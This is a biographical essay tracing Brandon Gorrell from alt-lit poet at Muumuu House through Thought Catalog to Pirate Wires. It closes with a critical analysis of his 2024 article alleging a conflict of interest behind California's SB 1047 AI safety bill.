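# Brandon Gorrell: from alt-lit poet to Pirate Wires editor

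## Early writing: Muumuu House, alt-lit and Thought Catalog

Brandon Gorrell is an American writer and editor who has worked mostly for online publications. As Brandon Scott Gorrell, he published a book of poems in 2009 with Muumuu House, the novelist Tao Lin's small press. He was later co-publisher of Thought Catalog, a web magazine of personal essays and lists. He then became an editor at Pirate Wires, Mike Solana's media company covering technology, politics and culture. There he wrote a newsletter of optimistic science news and, in July 2024, an article alleging a conflict of interest behind California's AI safety bill.

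No known author's note or interview confirms that the poet and the Pirate Wires editor are the same man, so the connection is inferred from the name. According to the Poetry Foundation's undated biography, *Brandon Scott Gorrell*, the poet was born in 1984, grew up in Harrisburg and Salt Lake City, and has a psychology degree from the University of Utah. The biography ends with him working as a freelance writer in Seattle and does not mention Pirate Wires. They are probably the same man, because the surname is uncommon and both careers are in web publishing, but it would take a statement from Gorrell or Pirate Wires to settle the question.

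### Muumuu House and alt-lit

Lin founded Muumuu House in 2008 as both a press and an online magazine. According to its website's news page, the press announced itself on 8 October that year with two forthcoming poetry books, one by Ellen Kennedy and one by Gorrell. Its only other new book before Megan Boyle's in November 2011 was a companion volume to Gorrell's, so Kennedy and Gorrell were its only authors for three years.

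The magazine side was much busier. It ran poems and stories alongside material few literary magazines would have printed, such as Gmail chats and selections from people's Twitter accounts. By late 2012, eighteen items on the site carried Gorrell's name, including one chat with Lin and another with the Ohio novelist Noah Cicero. Some of the titles read like short poems, such as "seeing a woman cough today made me sense a vague fear of death" and "Minimizing and Maximizing Mozilla Firefox Repeatedly", a story whose hero is called Godzilla.

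Readers now call this kind of writing alt-lit, short for alternative literature. The name came into use after Gorrell's book, in the summer of 2011, when Cory Stephens opened Tumblr and Twitter accounts called Alt Lit Gossip and covered these writers as a celebrity gossip site would. Josh Spilker later named Lin, Cicero and Gorrell as the movement's principal figures. But in Blaze Media's *The literary internet logs off*, Alex Perez, who followed the scene's blogs from early on, traces its beginnings to the short-fiction webzines of the mid-2000s and does not mention Gorrell.

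Commentators agree more about the style. Perez describes a flat tone, borrowed from Lin, and isolated narrators absorbed in online relationships and their trivia. The poet Kenneth Goldsmith, writing in *The New Yorker* in 2014, noted the lowercase letters, typos and wide-eyed sincerity. A journalist at The Daily Dot thought alt-lit writers cared more about capturing how people really behave online than about what writing workshops teach. The journalist added that even alt-lit's keenest supporters admitted most of it was amateurish.

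Jordan Castro, whom Lin also published, tried to explain what the group had in common in *Some Thoughts Re Muumuu House* (2011), an essay for the literary blog HTMLGIANT. Castro thought the writers shared an absence of "rhetoric". In Castro's account, most cultures are organized around some abstract purpose (money, God, being for or against something) and so depend on a belief in a universal right and wrong. The Muumuu House writers had dropped that belief and attended to cause and effect in concrete reality, so they listed actions and feelings plainly and refused to say what any of it ought to mean. Castro observed that the events in Gorrell's "relationship poem" seemed close to a transcript of real life. The essay is not worth much as criticism, since Castro finds nearly every piece on the site "incredibly funny" or "sweet", but it is better evidence of what the writers thought they were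 doing.

Besides publishing Gorrell, Muumuu House mainly helped him get noticed. Small Press Distribution took on the press's titles in March 2009, and *Nylon* and *Poets & Writers* ran articles about the press that year. In February 2010 the Poetry Foundation published poems from both of the press's first two books, and two months later the German weekly *Die Zeit* quoted from them.

The group was open about wanting this and joked about it. In HTMLGIANT's *AN INTERVIEW WITH AUDREY ALLENDALE FROM MUUMUU HOUSE* (2009), a person of that name said her main job was to advance the careers of Kennedy and Gorrell. She aimed to make them familiar to readers aged ten to twenty-five within two or three years, with enough professionalism to win mainstream approval and enough sarcasm that it would not feel like work. Asked what remarks made her want to leave a place, Allendale recited criticisms of Muumuu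 House. One was that the writing was lazy. Another was that it was odd for Lin to expect Gorrell's book to be "huge" in ten years' time when the group affected not to care about such things. The second complaint has some force, because the interview, though deadpan, was itself marketing for Gorrell.

### The 2009 collection

Muumuu House published *during my nervous breakdown i want to have a biographer present* on 20 June 2009. The poems are in lowercase ten-point Arial, the typeface of Gorrell's blog at the time, and many borrow the forms of the web pages they are about. *Poems for the Gmail Generation* (2009), a long, favourable review in The Rumpus, treats the book as an anxious ode to internet culture and quotes enough of it to show how the poems work.

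"brandon" is about a man who cannot sleep. Nearly every line begins with his name and a present-tense verb, so the poem reads like a list of status updates. He signs into Gmail chat and immediately signs out. He checks MySpace, where he has no messages, and Facebook, where someone has "body slammed" him, apparently one of the joke greetings that users could send each other. By 4:12 AM he has checked all his websites and thinks that his day is already over. A little later he goes back to Gmail.

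Almost all the lines are short, flat reports. In the one long line, brandon gives what he regards as a logical reason for his plan to drop the friends who post a bulletin every day: in real life he is comfortable only around quiet people, and posting daily is like screaming one's name at 200 contacts. This is the closest the poem comes to an argument about social media, though brandon is himself refreshing those sites in the middle of the night. The reviewer thought the third person let the narrator stand outside himself while broadcasting his embarrassment, and connected this with Facebook, whose prompts invite people to describe their own lives as if from the outside.

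In "gmail", the speaker has urges to leave his email alone for a week so that the backlog will give him "at least a minute or a minute and a half of extreme excitement". The comedy is in how carefully he has calculated the trade. Another poem, "the cell phone and the internet", takes the same idea to an extreme. Alex Bec (2009) picked it out as a favourite in *Brandon Scott Gorrell*, a short notice for the design site It's Nice That. Its speaker wants to receive every text and email of his life right now, because then "there would be no more questions" and he could move on. He wants to be done receiving messages and does not seem to care what they say.

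The rest of the book's technology comes from science fiction. The Goodreads description of *During My Nervous Breakdown I Want to Have a Biographer Present* promises a planetary war among humans, androids, robots and aliens, and Allendale summed up Gorrell as "science-fiction, funny". In "a calm, melodramatic, silent apocalypse", the speaker wants to be both a giant mass of flesh rolling over cities and a passenger in a dark spacecraft above the West Coast, watching himself do it with his face lit by the control panels. Buildings yield softly, and the only sound is a faint hum. The cities' inhabitants look at him nervously, tell him it is okay and lie down.

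The Rumpus reviewer saw the same split here as in the insomnia poem, between a self who acts and a self who watches, and read it as a picture of how people live online. That reading suits "brandon", which mentions websites, better than it suits the apocalypse. Gorrell gave a simpler explanation in an interview with the novelist Chris Killen, which the review quotes. He said he often imagined a huge wave crushing everything, because he felt alone among so many people, and that he did it "to relieve pressure".

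He was just as modest about his motives in a 2009 interview with Emily Nonko for *BOMB* magazine's blog. In the passage that Poetry Foundation reproduces, he guesses that the poems came from feeling bad, "kind of beautiful", lonely, or "like I wanted to write something to make people like me", or from "some other feeling/emotion". He is also self-deprecating in the poem "some inconceivable crisis thing", where he asks whether it is "legitimate to feel asinine about feeling asinine", acknowledging the self-absorption that a critic might find in his poems.

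The Foundation's biography lists his influences as Bret Easton Ellis, Richard Yates and Andy Warhol, and his themes as alienation, sex and identity. It does not explain how the three influenced him, though the connections are easy to guess. Ellis's narrators report brand names and atrocities in the same flat tone, and the apocalypse poem is written in a similar way. Yates wrote realist fiction about lonely and disappointed people. Warhol made art by repeating commercial images such as soup cans, and Gorrell could have taken from him both the repetition and the use of mass-produced imagery, such as a Gmail inbox.

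Reviewers liked the poems. The Rumpus praised an "imaginative new voice", and Bec found the book honest and stark, like the press's books generally. Bookslut and Fanzine also reviewed it, in June and September. One reader commented under the Rumpus review that the book worked better as a single long poem, since lines recur as motifs and the language hardly changes from page to page. The reader meant this kindly, but a less patient one could complain about the same repetition. The Rumpus reviewer noted that the words for anxiety and alienation appear in nearly every poem, and again in neon green starbursts on the back cover.

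The companion volume, *The Brandon Book Crisis*, drew the open hostility. Muumuu House issued it in May 2009 in 150 numbered copies. It consists of more than 140 pages of unedited chats, texts, voicemails and emails, most of them between Gorrell and Lin, about getting the poetry book printed. The Rumpus' *the brandon book crisis* (2009) repeated the press's description of it as a "thriller" about book design, with section headings that count down the days to the deadline. Each section opens with an email from the printing firm about fonts, layers or colours. Lin replies politely, with standard capitalization, and then looks for Gorrell, who is often offline.

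Jimmy Chen, reviewing the book in HTMLGIANT's *The Brandon Book Crisis* (2009), had expected irony but found two insecure young men who wanted their book to come out. He liked them for it and called them "full of heart". A commenter named Paul disagreed, writing that Dickens "never published unedited inane chat and pretended it was worth reading" and that such stunts would not help Lin's career. Lin replied that he had written five "excruciatingly edited" books. Another reader suggested judging the book as a kind of diary. A mock-scholarly review on a different blog, also titled *The Brandon Book Crisis*, focused on the book's white space and compared its appearance to a printed Outlook email.

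Paul's objection is fair for these pages, because nobody shaped them. But it does not apply to the poems, which are selected and arranged and have the inbox as a subject. The same press published the two books a month apart, and both are about the same people and software, so a hostile reader could easily conflate them.

The Poetry Foundation also calls Gorrell a novelist but names no novel, and there is no sign that he published one. The label may come from a novella of his that, according to Chen's review, Lin had forwarded to Melville House, an independent publisher in Brooklyn. The web publisher bear parade published his *Nervous Assface* in April 2009, but Muumuu House's news page has no entry for a novel, though it lists even the release of his book's cover and a promotional video.

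### Thought Catalog

Thought Catalog began publishing on 1 February 2010. Its founder, Chris Lavergne, had registered the domain two years earlier while working as a marketing strategist at Warner Bros. Records. In Digiday's *Thought Catalog Wants to Capture the Millennial Moment*, a profile from about 2012, Lavergne recalls wanting a place to publish that looked better than Tumblr and would earn enough from advertising to let him quit his job. The site was known early on for alt-lit, and Lin contributed regularly, so moving there was a small change for Gorrell.

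In March 2011, to show how productive the Muumuu House writers were, Castro credited Lin and Cicero with six books each and Gorrell with more than a hundred Thought Catalog articles. The site was then thirteen months old, so even if Gorrell had started on its first day, he had averaged nearly two articles a week. Castro doesn't say what the articles argued or how many dealt with technology. The essay does mention one about the way Gorrell and Lin talked to each other, which suggests that his subjects had not changed much since the chats.

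Gorrell seems to have edited Thought Catalog as well as written for it. *Thought Catalog editor, writer tells all*, published in the University of Vermont's student newspaper, The Vermont Cynic, is an interview with Ryan O'Connell, one of the site's best-known writers. O'Connell said he edited the site with "Stephanie, Brandon and the publisher Chris". The interview doesn't give Brandon's surname, but Gorrell is the obvious candidate. The four editors went through all the submissions, chose what interested them, and corrected and formatted articles every day. O'Connell complained that many people copied what they had seen on the site. The interview is undated, but he had been involved for about a year and a half and was due in Vermont on 8 February, which points to early 2012.

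The site grew quickly in those months. Digiday reported that its monthly readership rose from 800,000 in October to 2.5 million in January, and that it received more than 900 submissions a month and published between ten and seventeen posts a day. Nearly three-quarters of the readers were between 21 and 34. The posts ranged from reviews of museum shows to "50 Morbid Thoughts I'm Having at Work". O'Connell told The Hundreds, a clothing company's magazine, that the site felt democratic and that its writers did not talk down to their readers. Its critics saw a generation of young narcissists who took themselves too seriously, and HTMLGIANT's commenters had made much the same complaint about Muumuu House. By July 2014 the monthly audience had passed 34 million.

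Gorrell became co-publisher at some point during this growth, but it is unclear what the title involved. Digiday's profile refers to Lavergne alone as founder and publisher, says a sales executive, Alex Magnin, handled advertising, and does not name Gorrell. If O'Connell's "Brandon" is Gorrell, his known duties were reading a great many submissions by unknown writers and editing the usable ones, which was more direct preparation for an editor's job than writing poetry.

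Lavergne liked to say that Thought Catalog was a tech company whose "technology is language". The site depended on branded content, meaning articles matched to an advertiser's message, and on readers sharing links on social media. Gorrell, who had written about people waiting for notifications, now helped to run it.

Solana also wrote for Thought Catalog, in 2013, but no source reports that he and Gorrell met there. It is not known when Gorrell left, or whether he held an editorial job between Thought Catalog and Pirate Wires, which Solana founded in 2020. The freelance work in Seattle that the Poetry Foundation mentions could date from those years or earlier.

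## Editing Pirate Wires and writing The White Pill

### Solana's company

Thought Catalog depended on readers sharing its links. Mike Solana built Pirate Wires on the belief that such publications were doomed. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) argued that the web publishers of the 2010s never controlled their own distribution. He wrote that they relied on free traffic from Facebook and began to fail when Facebook asked them to pay for it. The New York Times, meanwhile, put up a paywall in 2011 and had a wide range of email newsletters by 2014. In Solana's view, a news company has always needed distribution, paying readers and advertisements. He thought Substack, which lets writers keep their own mailing lists, had finally made distribution easy to get.

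Solana started a podcast called Problematic in March 2020 and the Pirate Wires newsletter that summer. According to Wikipedia's article *Pirate Wires*, as it stood in March 2026, he chose the name because it reminded him of internet piracy and pirate radio, among other things. Two years later, it was still Solana's "irreverent, pointed Substack", as Suderman (2022) described it in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*.

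The expansion came after Solana raised a round of financing in about January 2023. That June, in *The Boy Who Cried Extinction*, Solana (2023) promised readers a Morning Report every Tuesday and Thursday, The White Pill on Saturdays and his own letter every other Friday, with guest reporting in between. The company also started The Industry, about the technology business, and Dolores Park, about San Francisco politics. In an undated welcome note, Solana told readers that Pirate Wires would stay behind a paywall because writing for social media algorithms and advertising revenue "inevitably flattens to a single voice".

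A subscription costs $20 a month or $120 a year. The Wikipedia article says there are more than 100,000 paying subscribers, which would bring in about $12 million a year at the annual rate. That seems a lot for a small newsroom. The article's summary box lists "100,000+ subscribers" without saying they pay, so the figure probably includes people who get free emails.

Most outside observers place Pirate Wires on the right, but they disagree about where. Wikipedia cites The Guardian calling it a "conservative newsletter", Politico "libertarian-leaning" and UnHerd a "MAGA-adjacent website". Its targets include Anthony Fauci, the head of NPR, diversity programmes at Google and, above all, San Francisco's liberal politicians, according to a Business Insider passage by Zoë Bernard reprinted in Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024). Solana's own opinions are mixed. In the opening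 of The Atlantic's profile, which appears in RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), he praises J. D. Vance, calls Donald Trump a clown ("though not entirely in a bad way") and proposes statehood for the moon.

Solana is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel founded. Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* introduced him in October 2025 as both that and editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires. He therefore promotes a technology investor while editing a publication about technology.

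It is harder to establish whether the firm paid for Pirate Wires. According to the Wikipedia article, Founders Fund and Thiel funded the newsletter, but that sentence has no footnote of its own, and the nearest one, at the end of the paragraph, cites The Atlantic's profile. Solana did not name his investors when writing about the financing round, and he says the company is fully independent. The claim is plausible given his position at the firm, but it remains unconfirmed without a statement from the company or an investor.

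Even if Thiel never put in a dollar, Solana is not fully independent of the industry, and he is open about that. In *We Are the Media Now* he asked the heads of famous technology companies to contact him about team subscriptions, and to bring their scoops to a "value-aligned company" instead of to reporters who hate them. He also wrote that readers trust writers who admit their biases. He has a point, though readers who know about a bias still have to check the work. Pirate Wires has disclosed at least one awkward connection. When it reported in December 2024 on a campaign against the betting site Polymarket, it told readers that Polymarket was an advertiser.

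### Gorrell's job

No source gives the date when Gorrell joined Pirate Wires. The earliest dated evidence of his title is a listing for *The White Pill* in Reletter, a newsletter directory, from about 21 September 2023, which names him as managing editor of Pirate Wires. He must have joined somewhat earlier, since the listing already puts him first among The White Pill's four individual writers, ahead of River Page, Nick Russo and Owen Lewis.

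A managing editor normally assigns pieces, edits them and keeps the publication on schedule, which at Pirate Wires meant four or five regular mailings a week. In February 2024 the host of the Tech Policy Podcast, a show from the Washington think tank TechFreedom, called Gorrell executive editor instead, which could reflect a promotion or a mistake. Reletter's *Pirate Wires*, a second directory listing, lists him as managing editor in a copy from December 2024, but its newest posts were then a year old, so it doesn't show his title at the end of 2024.

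His present position is unclear. The Wikipedia article names five editors besides Solana (Blake Dodge, Riley Nork, Harris Sockel, G.B. Rango and Ashley Rindsberg), but not Gorrell. It cites the company's page of writers, accessed on 14 September 2025. He may have left by then, or the list may be incomplete. The last dated evidence of him at Pirate Wires is his July 2024 article on California's AI bill, and no source dated 2025 or 2026 shows him working there or anywhere else.

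### The White Pill

In internet slang, a "black pill" is a conversion to despair, and a "white pill" is a reason for hope. In his welcome note, Solana called the newsletter "our optimistic, aspirational science and technology vertical". It came out on Saturday mornings, and issue 21 went out on 2 September 2023. If Gorrell and his colleagues never sent more than one issue a week, the first came out no later than mid-April, about three months after the financing round. They skipped a few weeks before sending issue 40 on 10 February 2024. The dates of any later issues are unknown.

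The format hardly changed. Each issue opened with a chatty greeting, followed by sections on space, energy and science, and medicine, then a list of start-up investments and some "fun stuff". Most items summarised other people's reporting, with the source in brackets, but the writers also did interviews. In issue 19 they interviewed Augustus Doricko of Rainmaker, a geoengineering start-up. They also spoke to Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, about how Martian colonists would farm and make money, and to Phil Metzger, who co-founded a NASA laboratory, about the uses of moon dust.

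Optimists tend to believe things too early, and the issue of 29 July 2023 was a good test of that tendency. In its introduction, Pirate Wires (2023) promised "banger after banger", including the "Superconductivity Question" then exciting people on Twitter. Researchers in South Korea had announced a material that seemed to conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature. Calling it a question allowed for the claim being wrong, and within weeks other laboratories had failed to reproduce the result.

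Issue 26, which Pirate Wires published under Gorrell's byline on 7 October 2023, was titled "The Possibility of a Warp Drive Narrows" and led with disappointing news. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had just found that antimatter falls downward, as ordinary matter does. If it had fallen upward, people who hope for antigravity and exotic spacecraft would have had some evidence to build on. The rest of the teaser mentioned "a significant development in ai" and a short film about space hotels. The newsletter generally covered AI alongside topics like these.

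Issue 30, which Pirate Wires sent out in November 2023, shows this. Seven of its 23 items, not counting the investment list, are about AI. Six of those are in a section called "Energy, Science, AI", where they outnumber everything else. But none is a main story. The section leads with Japan's JT-60SA, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor about half the size of ITER, the international project under construction in France. Its engineers hope eventually to hold plasma at 200 million degrees Celsius for 100 seconds. The second story is about the discovery that light can knock water molecules off a surface without heating them, which might triple or quadruple the output of solar desalination plants.

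The AI news comes further down, in bullet points. Developers at OpenAI's first conference had built a sports commentator that watches a video and narrates the action. Paying users could now make custom versions of ChatGPT by uploading files and instructions. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok drew on relevant tweets, which reminded the writer of adding "reddit" to a Google search, "but better". Two AI systems had negotiated a confidentiality agreement in minutes, leaving a human lawyer only to sign it. The writer was interested in whether these things were clever or useful, and did not ask what happens to the lawyers or who is responsible for a contract that no person negotiated. The newsletter also included an AI-generated picture of a lunar oxygen plant, captioned "not sure what that other planet is".

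The items on medicine were more careful. Surgeons in New York had transplanted a whole eye for the first time, and the writer made clear that the patient was not expected to see with it. A spinal implant had allowed a man with Parkinson's disease to walk again, but it was too expensive for wide use. The writer agreed with some of the mockery of Humane's AI pin, a wearable device that projects its controls onto the user's palm, but found the hand gestures "evocative". Humane stopped selling the pin in February 2025.

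The investment list deserves more suspicion. In issue 30 it covered nine companies that had raised about $87 million between them, including makers of robotic fish, a robot companion for old people and a device for turning air into fuel. The writers attributed technical promises to the companies, but a reader could easily take a funding round as a sign that a product works, when it shows only that investors hope it will. Owen Lewis, one of the contributors, may also have had a conflict of interest, because he had founded Fusion Energy Capital and The White Pill regularly ran good news about fusion, though there is no evidence that he wrote the reactor item.

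AI became more prominent in the newsletter over time. In July 2023 the introduction listed its subjects as "space, science, engineering, energy, medicine and tech", and the September list was much the same. By issue 40, the list was "space, science, engineering, AI, and more" (Pirate Wires, 2024). The writers once went beyond reporting to make a recommendation, saying in Pirate Wires' *Teach Kids GPT* (2023) that they would "advocate for teaching kids GPT", as more school districts had begun to do.

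Issue 40 also had the newsletter's best case for AI as a tool of discovery, which was its use in reading Roman scrolls. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD buried a library at Herculaneum, where excavators found about 1,800 papyrus scrolls in the eighteenth century. The scrolls are so charred that unrolling them turns them to ash, so researchers scan them, unwrap them virtually and use AI to pick out the ink. This work was promising in February 2024 and has held up well. In June 2026 the University of Kentucky (2026) announced that its team had virtually unwrapped one entire scroll and could read nearly five feet of text in 20 columns.

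This work is very different from the poems, in which a man refreshes his inbox at four in the morning and imagines cities going under. If the same person wrote both, he kept his taste for science fiction, but his attitude toward technology changed, at least in what he published.

### Reject doomerism

Doomerism is a critics' word for pessimism about the future. People use it especially of the belief that AI may destroy humanity, so Gorrell could have meant either when he called a 2023 piece "Reject Doomerism!!". The narrower sense was certainly in the air at Pirate Wires. Solana's *The Boy Who Cried Extinction* appeared three days after hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. (The title is an odd choice for a sceptic, since the wolf does come in the end.)

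But the broader sense fits Gorrell's other work better. On 22 February 2024 he talked about The White Pill for 55 minutes on the Tech Policy Podcast. The show's description, in Metacast's *#367* (2024), lists seven topics, none of them AI: negativity on social media, lasers, space exploration, the Big Bang, advances in IVF, the Pirate Wires brand and "Breaking the New York Times / NPR decel monoculture". "Decel" is short for decelerationist, an insulting name for someone who wants to slow technological progress. The phrase is the show's and not necessarily Gorrell's, though Solana also uses the word "decel". Solana had been making the same general complaint for a decade. *Mike Solana*, Wikipedia's article about him, cites his 2014 *Wired* article "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology".

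The White Pill responds to the complaint with a weekly list of successes. If people hear about every failure and few of the successes, they will think the world is going worse than it is, and the list should help. This reply to gloomy news seems right both to optimists and to people who are pessimistic because others are.

 

It does not help readers judge the size of any one danger, however. A new reactor in Japan and a better treatment for Parkinson's do not affect whether people will be able to control very capable AI systems, so someone could be delighted by both and still think a disaster likely. The number of cheerful items is weak evidence even about progress in general, because the writers picked them for being cheerful, just as a newspaper editor picks a plane crash over the flights that landed. Many earlier scares about technology came to nothing, which is a reason to be wary of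 alarm, but it counts for less when the technology has no close precedent. Some of the good news also describes what worries people about AI. Software that can negotiate a contract without supervision saves a lawyer's afternoon, but people also worry about AI acting without supervision.

Elsewhere, Pirate Wires was already covering AI as a political subject. In July 2024, Solana boasted that his company had been the first outlet to cover what he called "Google's racist Gemini disaster", a row over the images of people that Google's AI model produced. It broke out in February 2024, the same month as issue 40 and the podcast.

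## The 2024 article on California's AI safety bill

### The bill and its backers

Gorrell took up AI politics five months after the Gemini row, in an article about a bill before the California legislature. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the state Senate first passed it that May by 32 votes to 1, as Maria Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to submit these plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models they controlled. They would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

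In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed the dangers he had in mind: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and automated crime. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use at low cost. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which supported the bill, stressed that developers risked having to pay damages if they had not taken "reasonable care" to prevent a harm.

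In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it. Its sponsors are outside groups that propose or back it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS is a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks that regards AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group. The third was Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, it came up with CalCompute.

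CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account, describes Open Philanthropy as the main funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and says the organisation made AI safety a priority in 2016. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* says the couple and many early employees sympathised with EA, and that the organisation is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare. Gorrell called it EA's "philanthropy arm", a slightly loose but reasonable description. The grants help explain how CAIS could afford to get involved in legislation. They did not give CAIS or its donors a share in any company's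 profits, so the conflict of interest Gorrell alleged had to come from another source.

### Gorrell's case against Hendrycks

Pirate Wires published Gorrell's article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, on 19 July 2024 (Pirate Wires, 2024). A sign-up page for the article is dated 19 June (Gorrell, 2024), but that must be a mistake, because the article mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July.

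According to the article, Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, and CAIS set up the Action Fund to lobby. Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor his bill, which the fund wrote "in all but name". The bill required outside audits of large AI models. Meanwhile, Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched publicly on 16 July with tools that developers might need to comply. The article argued that if the bill became law, Hendrycks could make money from a market he had helped to create, and his company might also end up setting the standards by which everyone judged whether a model was safe.

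The early steps are well supported, though they sound more suspicious in sequence than they are. In the full text on Pirate Wires, Gorrell cites a podcast interview from May in which Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, discussed the fund's origins. Calvin said CAIS created it "partially" because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking questions, and CAIS wanted to do more direct policy work than a charity can. Setting up a separate fund for this is ordinary in the United States, where tax law limits how much charities may lobby. Calvin also said that Wiener published a statement of intent in mid-2023, then asked CAIS and the other sponsors to help develop it.

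So Wiener seems to have started the process. Astral Codex Ten cites a *New York Times* report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, and Alexander adds that an ex-girlfriend of his own had once explained AI risk to the senator. Hendrycks could still have had a conflict of interest, however. In a later Pirate Wires essay, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean W. Ball says that Hendrycks co-founded the company while he was drafting the bill. If that is right, Hendrycks could have known what the law might require before his competitors did.

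Calvin disputed the order of events after the article came out, and Pirate Wires added an editor's note. He told the editors that CAIS created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The note quotes his podcast remarks to dispute this and concludes that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. Calvin had placed the request to co-sponsor before the fund's creation, but the difference hardly matters to the allegation, because Wiener approached CAIS first in both versions.

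The claim that the fund wrote the bill is much weaker. When the podcast's host asked who the bill's "author" was, Calvin answered that his side had given technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Gorrell wondered whether this was "an issue of semantics" and moved on to how well Hendrycks knew the bill. Hendrycks had posted a detailed thread that defended the bill's provisions and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, urging people to contact their legislators. He had also testified for the bill before a legislative committee.

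This shows that Hendrycks understood the bill and wanted it to pass, but not that he wrote it. Calvin had an obvious reason to play down the fund's role, but Gorrell produced no draft, email or witness to contradict him. The bill also had two other sponsors, and one of its main provisions, CalCompute, came from one of them. The evidence does support the more limited claim in the article's summary, that the lobbying arm "helped draft the bill".

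In the step about audits, the article originally said that the Frontier Model Division, a state agency the bill would have created, could designate the outside auditors. Another editor's note corrected this to say that the bill merely allowed third-party audits and compliance partners. The mistake favoured Gorrell's argument. Gray Swan, whose co-founder had helped with the law, would have an obvious advantage if a state agency chose the auditors, but developers choosing for themselves could ignore it. Bustamante reports that less than four weeks later, Wiener dropped the agency from the bill in a set of amendments that responded to advice from the industry.

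Gray Swan's first two products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. In posts on 17 July, Hendrycks had already written that offering the audits the bill required was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such efforts there. He compared the audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC, saying that an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, but would not judge whether its testing was good enough.

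Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". His main reply, and the best point in the article, is that an auditor like PwC needs something to audit. A developer would first have to test its model, and might use a tool like Shade. Gray Swan could therefore profit from the law without auditing anyone, just as a maker of smoke alarms can profit from fire inspections. Hendrycks's distinction between two kinds of audit does not rule this out.

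Gorrell did not estimate how much money was at stake. SB 1047 covered only very large models, so it would have applied directly to only a few developers, most of them rich enough to build their own testing tools. Some might have bought from Gray Swan, but they might have done so even without the law.

In his other replies to Hendrycks, Gorrell was right that "advisor" was an incomplete description, since Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". He also objected that Hendrycks had denied only an intention or a plan to offer audits, and had not ruled them out. He was reading a lot into the wording, because someone asked about a new company's future can do little but describe its plans.

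The article also mentions a contract worth about £129,000 that Gray Swan had won from the British government, for work on safeguards and on measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Gorrell thought the contract "arguably" put the company in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain. This is a weak inference, because outside groups do not sponsor bills in Parliament as they do in California, and a small testing contract does not give a company a role in making law. The contract may also count against the article's main argument, since Gray Swan found a government customer without SB 1047.

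Gorrell's final claim was that Hendrycks and Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" over the AI sector. That would have required the bill to pass, developers to choose Gray Swan's tools over their own and everyone else's, and the industry to accept the results as best practice. Gorrell hedged all of it with "could" and "might", and phrased his main accusation as a question.

Hendrycks was already answering accusations of a conflict of interest in his Wednesday posts, two days before Gorrell's article appeared. Gorrell gathered the accusations into one account, with quotations and a sequence of events, and included parts of the other side's answers so readers could see where he and Hendrycks disagreed. The article mentions no attempt to interview Hendrycks before publication.

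### Hendrycks gives up his stake

Six days later, on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said in a statement that it held no position on SB 1047, that its business model did not depend on the bill, and that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company. That was firmer than Hendrycks's remark about intentions and plans. The company also said its products "are not and will not be designed to satisfy" the bill's auditing requirements. This partly answers the point about Shade, though a developer could still use a testing tool in ways it was not designed for.

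The statement also said that Hendrycks would divest his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

Ball's essay claimed some credit for Pirate Wires, noting that Hendrycks announced the divestment after the company's coverage. The timing is correct, but Gray Swan's statement does not mention Gorrell's article, and Fortune (2024) attributed the decision to criticism in general. The article probably added to the pressure, but it is impossible to say how much because the accusations had begun before it came out.

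The divestment confirms that Hendrycks had a financial interest in Gray Swan, so Gorrell's question was reasonable. Hendrycks kept supporting the bill after giving up his stake, which is some evidence that he had not backed it to make money. It is not proof, because he could have divested either to end a distraction or because he had been found out. As an adviser, he could still influence Gray Swan's methods, so the divestment gave people who worried about his power over safety standards little reason to stop worrying.

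Scott Alexander defended Hendrycks that autumn on Astral Codex Ten, in an account of the bill that drew on anonymous sources among its supporters. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after "trolls" tried to present it as a conflict of interest. After readers questioned this, Alexander added in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down.

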